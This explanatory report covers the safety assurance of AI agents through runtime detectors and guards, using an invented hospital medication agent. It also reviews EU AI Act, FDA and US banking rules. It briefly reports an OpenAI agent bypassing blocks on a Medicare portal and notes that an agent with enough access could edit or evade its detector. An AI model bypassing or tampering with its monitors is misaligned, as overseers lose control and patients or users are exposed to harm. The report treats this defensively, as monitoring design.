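A channel is "perfect" here if it never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs, even if it breaches less important requirements. The term covers the channel's whole design, including parts that aren't software. It excludes hardware breakdowns, for simplicity, and causes shared with the other channel, which belong in *C*. Unnecessary alarms need a separate estimate. A proof that the code matches its specification is good evidence of perfection, but the specification may be wrong. For a monitor, perfection also refers only to the property its designers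 chose to check. A perfect dose guard with too high a maximum in its table would let through every overdose up to that figure.

A learned detector that has already missed a failure therefore earns no credit under the theorem. It is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is no better than the agent's own failure rate. The detector may still prevent a lot of harm, but the hospital has to show this by measuring how often the agent and the detector fail together. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand…*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel. This relaxes the condition somewhat, but a detector that misses 1 failure in 20 is unlikely to qualify.

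### Simple guards or evidence about the model

If only simple components can support such claims, perhaps safety arguments should depend on them alone. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) comes close to this view. It distinguishes "safe AI", where developers try to make the model itself trustworthy, from the "safe use of AI", where engineers treat the model as an untrusted black box and check it from outside. It recommends the second, with external monitors, several layers of protection and a safe state to fall back on.

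An engineer who understands how a component works can have confidence in it before testing, which makes the test results stronger evidence. As explained earlier, *n* hours without failure normally give only even odds of another *n* hours without failure. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that someone who was already 95% confident that the system contains no faults could expect about another 10*n* hours. They think nobody understands a large model well enough to have that confidence before testing.

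Bloomfield and Rushby also worry about rare faults. One system might have 100 serious faults that each appear once in 100 million uses, and another might have 100,000 that each appear once in 100 billion. Both would fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the first system's developers would have seen practically all its faults and could have repaired them, while the second system's developers would have seen about 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that language models resemble the second system and that their serious failures will therefore not decline much as the models improve. The example shows how that could happen, but its figures were not measured on any model.

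The opposing view is that the safety argument has to give weight to tests of the agent and to learned detectors, since otherwise the hospital could make no argument about its most dangerous errors. Working out what "hold apixaban, GI bleed" in a doctor's note means for the discharge list requires an understanding of language, and nobody has written a simple program that does this dependably. A guard against misreading such notes would therefore have to contain a language model itself.

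Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of this. For general agents, they write, correctness is hard to specify and hard to check, and the checker will probably need AI as well. They ask that such checkers differ from the systems they monitor and be demonstrably more reliable. In the earlier report, they describe a spectrum between the two approaches and say that both are needed. The remaining dispute is over how strong a claim the evidence about a model can support. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, which is the hospital's limit. Evidence about the model and a learned detector could therefore contribute substantially to the hospital's case if the tests are representative, but it could not support aviation's far stricter targets.

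The hospital can also combine the approaches in layers. Nuclear plants have an ordinary control system, a second system that steers the plant back into safe limits, and a simple shutdown system as the last resort. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the safety claim depends on the shutdown system, while the second system makes expensive shutdowns rarer. A learned detector could similarly reduce how often a final guard has to block a list, by sending doubtful cases back early. This works only for harms that the final guard can recognise.

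Changing the task can allow a simple guard to prevent more harms. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus that no longer needs AI to recognise pedestrians because it runs on its own closed track. Similarly, the hospital could require doctors to enter every stopped drug in a separate register. A guard could then block any discharge list that contains a registered drug until a doctor confirms it, without interpreting any notes. Doctors would have more to enter and would sometimes forget, so the hospital would still need the learned detector. But for the kind of error that put apixaban back on the list, the register and guard seem a better basis for a safety claim than a more accurate judge.

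### Assurance of the detector itself

Since the hospital's claim depends on the detector, the detector needs its own assurance case. That case starts with a specification of which failures the detector must flag, how long before discharge it must flag them, and how many false alarms it may raise. Choosing the wrong property to monitor can be dangerous even if the detector works as specified.

Littlewood and Rushby describe a false alarm on an American Airlines flight in 1997. A monitor meant to detect faults in one of the aircraft's data connections treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible data. When the aircraft stalled and did roll that fast, the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' main displays went blank for a while as they struggled to recover control. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring properties taken directly from the system's safety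 case. For the hospital, "no drug that a doctor stopped is on the list" is a better property than "the agent fetched the round notes". A monitor checking the second property would have raised no alarm in the apixaban run, because the agent did fetch the notes.

Evaluators can then test the detector by planting faults at different points. If they add apixaban to a finished medication list while the chart link is working, a detector that reads the chart will find the conflict. If they break the link instead, the agent and the detector receive the same false record, and the detector raises no alarm. Only this second test reveals the common cause of both failures. Evaluators should also cut off pages of notes, swap units and delay the detector's own data, because a clean result for one kind of fault supports a claim only about that kind.

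The detector will sometimes stop working, and when it does, the lack of alarms will look the same as a sound run. Suppose it is unavailable for 1% of the present agent's cases. If the harness releases lists whenever there is no alarm, about 7 more harmful failures a year get through, which uses up most of the hospital's limit. The harness should release a list only after the detector has approved it, and pass the case to a pharmacist if no verdict arrives in time. At 20 minutes a case, the 1,000 extra reviews would take pharmacists about 330 hours a year.

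The harness must also correctly determine whether the detector is working. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005, although its other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one the system had selected as healthier could not send its commands. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that unit's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The hospital could guard against a similar mistake by sending a list with a known error through the whole process every hour and confirming that it reaches a pharmacist.

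The detector also has to be separate from the agent and protected from it. Bloomfield and Rushby object to safeguards built into a model because these depend on the same picture of the situation as the model's output and so can inherit its errors. An agent with enough access could also change an external detector or bypass it, as the OpenAI agent bypassed the blocks on the Medicare portal. The medication detector should therefore run under a separate account, and the agent should not have permission to edit the detector's code, threshold or logs. The detector should fetch the round notes itself instead of accepting the agent's copy. Only the component that releases approved lists should hold the password for the pharmacy system, so that the agent cannot send a list directly.

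After deployment, the hospital can monitor some of the smaller claims in its case for early signs of trouble, using measures that engineers call *safety performance indicators*. For a self-driving car, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest counting how often it comes within a metre of a pedestrian, since many near approaches would cast doubt on the claim that it avoids collisions. The hospital could count the discharges in which the ward chart and the round notes disagree about a stopped drug. If a software update broke the chart link and the rate rose from its usual 2% (five or six discharges a day) to 6% (about 16 a day), staff could notice within days, possibly before any patient had been harmed.

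## What laws, standards and sector practice require

The hospital chose its own limit of 10 harmful failures per 100,000 cases, and current law would leave that choice to the hospital or its supplier. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the US guidance for banks sets a failure rate for agents or requires a runtime detector. They mostly require or recommend processes such as testing, logging and monitoring, which a detector can help with.

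### Which systems the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use, and fewer on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The duties described here apply only to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes biometric identification and some financial uses. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under one of the laws listed in Annex I, which include those on medical devices.

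The duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. The law presumes that a provider who follows such a standard meets the duties it covers, but no provider can yet rely on this for accuracy or human oversight.

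If the invented hospital is in the EU and its medication agent counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, the Act's duties would apply from August 2028. They could still change, because the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing product law gives equal protection and the Act's requirements can be reduced.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A scanner that stays the same could remain exempt for years, but an agent whose underlying model is replaced every three months would lose the exemption at its first update if regulators treat a new model as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

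The amendment also redefined "safety component" in a way that could cover detectors. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The medication detector has this purpose. If it uses AI and is part of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, it would seem to be a high-risk system too.

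### Testing, accuracy and logs

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The thresholds must suit the system's purpose, but the article gives no values. The hospital's limit would qualify, as would one ten times looser if the provider could justify it. Setting the threshold in advance at least prevents a provider from choosing a limit to fit the results.

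The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Providers must declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The medication agent's provider might declare that 86% of its lists are correct. A buyer could not tell from this figure how many of the wrong lists would harm a patient, or whether those lists would always go to the same kinds of patient.

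High-risk systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including faults in the systems around them, such as the defective link to the ward chart. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible solutions, so a provider could add either a detector that reads the round notes or a register of stopped drugs.

*Article 15*, a non-binding checklist from the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes an item on having an alert system that detects unusual behaviour and notifies people when performance drops. The item is yes-or-no, so a detector that never flagged a harmful failure in time could still get a "yes".

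The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system in operation and follow its performance after sale. For remote biometric identification, the article lists the minimum contents of the logs, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems have to work out which events are relevant.

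In the apixaban case, a log might record only that the agent fetched the ward chart at 9:14. An investigator could not tell from this whether the link had dropped the "stopped" field or the model had overlooked it, but could if the log also kept the chart system's full response.

Even full system logs may leave out what the people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. It also argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor handovers or oversight that nobody really exercised. For example, a log may show that a pharmacist approved a flagged list but not whether she opened the round notes first. The paper's argument is one reading of the law, not a ruling, but the hospital would need records of its pharmacists' actions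 anyway to measure how well they respond to alarms.

### Whether human oversight requires a detector

The European Commission's *Article 14* comes closest to requiring runtime detection. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- monitor the system and notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
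- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system in a safe state.

The article does not specify whether people must notice anomalies by themselves or with the help of software. The hospital's agent takes three million steps a year, or about 8,200 a day. If pharmacists read each finished list for 20 minutes instead of checking every step, they would still need about 33,000 hours a year, the full-time work of 20 pharmacists. The hospital could employ them, so the article doesn't strictly require a detector. For most organisations, however, a detector that selects cases for review may be the only affordable way to oversee an agent at this scale.

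A stop button is also harder to design for an agent than for a machine that can just be switched off. If someone presses it after the agent has cancelled an old prescription but before it has issued the new one, the harness can reach a safe state only by finishing the change, reversing it, or handing the case to a person.

Awareness of over-reliance is probably the weakest of these safeguards. In the Pakistani trial described earlier, even doctors trained in AI did worse when its advice contained errors. The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Exceptions apply in policing, border control, migration and asylum where the rule is disproportionate under the law. The rule specifies how many people must confirm a match but doesn't set a failure rate.

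### Medical software in the United States

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some health software from US medical-device regulation. It excludes software for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing. It also excludes software that supports a health professional's decision if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A language model that suggests changes to a medication list and shows the doctor its reasons and sources might therefore be exempt. The medication agent would be hard to fit into this exemption because the agent, not the doctor, sends the list to the pharmacy.

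In December 2024, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published final guidance on *predetermined change control plans* for software that is a medical device. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. This could suit an agent whose model changes often, but only if the manufacturer can describe the changes in advance, which is difficult when another company supplies the model. The guidance requires manufacturers to set criteria that a changed device must meet, but it prescribes no general error rate or runtime detector.

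### Functional safety

IEC 61508, the industrial standard described earlier, does set numerical targets, but its methods depend on engineers being able to specify and verify the software. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on using AI in safety functions, sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. A large language model that interprets doctors' notes would probably belong in the third class, or at best the second.

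The report also discusses supervising functions that keep an AI component within safe limits, much like the guards described earlier. But a technical report contains no requirements, so a company can't claim a safety integrity level for an agent by following it.

European law on AI in machines is also unfinished. The 2026 amendment removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

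### US banks

On 17 April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them under their own risk management.

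The guidance is also not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act if poor management of models leads to illegal or unsafe practices.

Under the guidance, experts who are independent enough to object should examine the design of each model within its scope and compare the model's output with real outcomes. The bank sets its own performance thresholds, monitors the model in use, and considers repairing or rebuilding it if results fall outside those thresholds. The bank should also look for shared data or assumptions that could make several models fail for the same reason. These practices also apply to models from outside suppliers, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

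Oddly, a bank that followed the guidance's definition of a model to the letter could validate a runtime detector but not the agent it monitors. Suppose the bank uses an agent to prepare loan assessments, a guard to block any loan above a fixed amount, and a statistical detector trained on past runs. The guidance excludes the agent because it is generative and the guard because it is a fixed rule. The detector turns data into a risk estimate, so it seems to count as a model unless it is also generative.

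This gap may be temporary. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Unnamed sources cited in The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) said regulators were asking banks, in writing and in conversation, how they use AI, but had not yet prescribed rules.

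### Detectors in use

Two products mentioned earlier show what developers and hospitals measure when no law requires it. In Claude Code, the agent may run commands on a programmer's computer, and the filter blocks some of them, usually without asking a person. Anthropic has published the filter's rates of false alarms and missed dangerous actions, but these are the company's own figures.

Unlike an agent, the sepsis software used in US hospitals only warns staff, who decide whether to treat the patient. Outside researchers measured how many cases it catches and how many of its alarms are false, and hospitals could use these figures to estimate the workload and the number of missed cases before switching it on. A buyer of a medication agent would need the same information about its detector, but a provider could satisfy Article 15's duty to declare accuracy by giving only combined figures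 for the agent and detector.

### Incident reports and monitoring after sale

Providers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, they will generally have 15 days after learning of an incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most widespread incidents or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the authority to act within seven days of the notification. For medical devices, reports of harm to patients go through existing device law instead.

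The amendment did not postpone the article on reporting serious incidents. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start only in December 2027 and August 2028, so the reporting duty seems to have little practical effect before then. The European Commission has published a draft template for these reports (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

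OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach at least 29 days after its security team had documented it, almost twice the EU's general limit. The EU rules did not apply to this case. Even if they had, the deadline would not have shortened the nearly eight weeks before the team found the breach, because the period starts only once the company knows about it.

Incident reporting has a serious weakness in that it can miss silent failures. If a patient takes apixaban at home and bleeds a week later, her doctor may treat the bleeding without connecting it to an error in her discharge medication list. The provider then has nothing to report. A provider with a good detector may therefore report more incidents than one with a worse product and no detector, so authorities should not treat a low number of reports as evidence of safety.

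The European Commission's *Article 72* partly addresses this problem. Providers must actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. This could cover an agent and a separate detector that both rely on the same faulty record. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by September 2027. For detectors, the most useful addition would be regular checks of runs they did not flag.

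### Model updates and outside assessment

An update to the model can change how the agent fails, so earlier results for the detector may no longer apply. Under the EU amendment, an exempt system becomes subject to the full set of duties if its design changes significantly, including a new conformity assessment. Under the US banking guidance, how often a model is validated depends partly on how often it changes. But a company could re-test the agent after an update and find fewer failures without checking whether the detector still catches the remaining ones.

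Outside assessors will examine only some high-risk systems. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. For medical devices and other products in Annex I, the law governing the product determines whether a notified body is involved. The EU's AI Office can inspect systems, order companies to give it access, and appoint independent auditors. Its powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and they exclude Annex I products.

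In the United States, six leading AI companies have voluntarily agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to form internal safety teams, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The White House named the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply.

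These mechanisms differ in how much they can show about a detector:

| Mechanism | What it examines | What it can show about a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer FOKUS checklist | Whether an alert system is in place | Only that it exists |
| Incident reports | Harm that somebody noticed | Individual misses, but not how common they are |
| Monitoring after sale | Performance data from real use | Coverage, if the provider also checks runs without alarms |
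| EU conformity assessment | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements | Coverage, if the provider's tests include failures for the detector to find |
| Validation at a bank | A model's output compared with real outcomes | Missed failures and false alarms, if the detector counts as a model |
| Auditors at the six US companies | To be settled by the standards due in January 2027 | Not yet known |

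The hospital could write a test of the detector into its contract with the supplier, without waiting for regulators to require one, and have it repeated after every model update. If the detector catches 59 planted failures in a row, the hospital can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of failures of that kind. The 59 should include failures created by breaking the chart link as well as errors added to finished lists.
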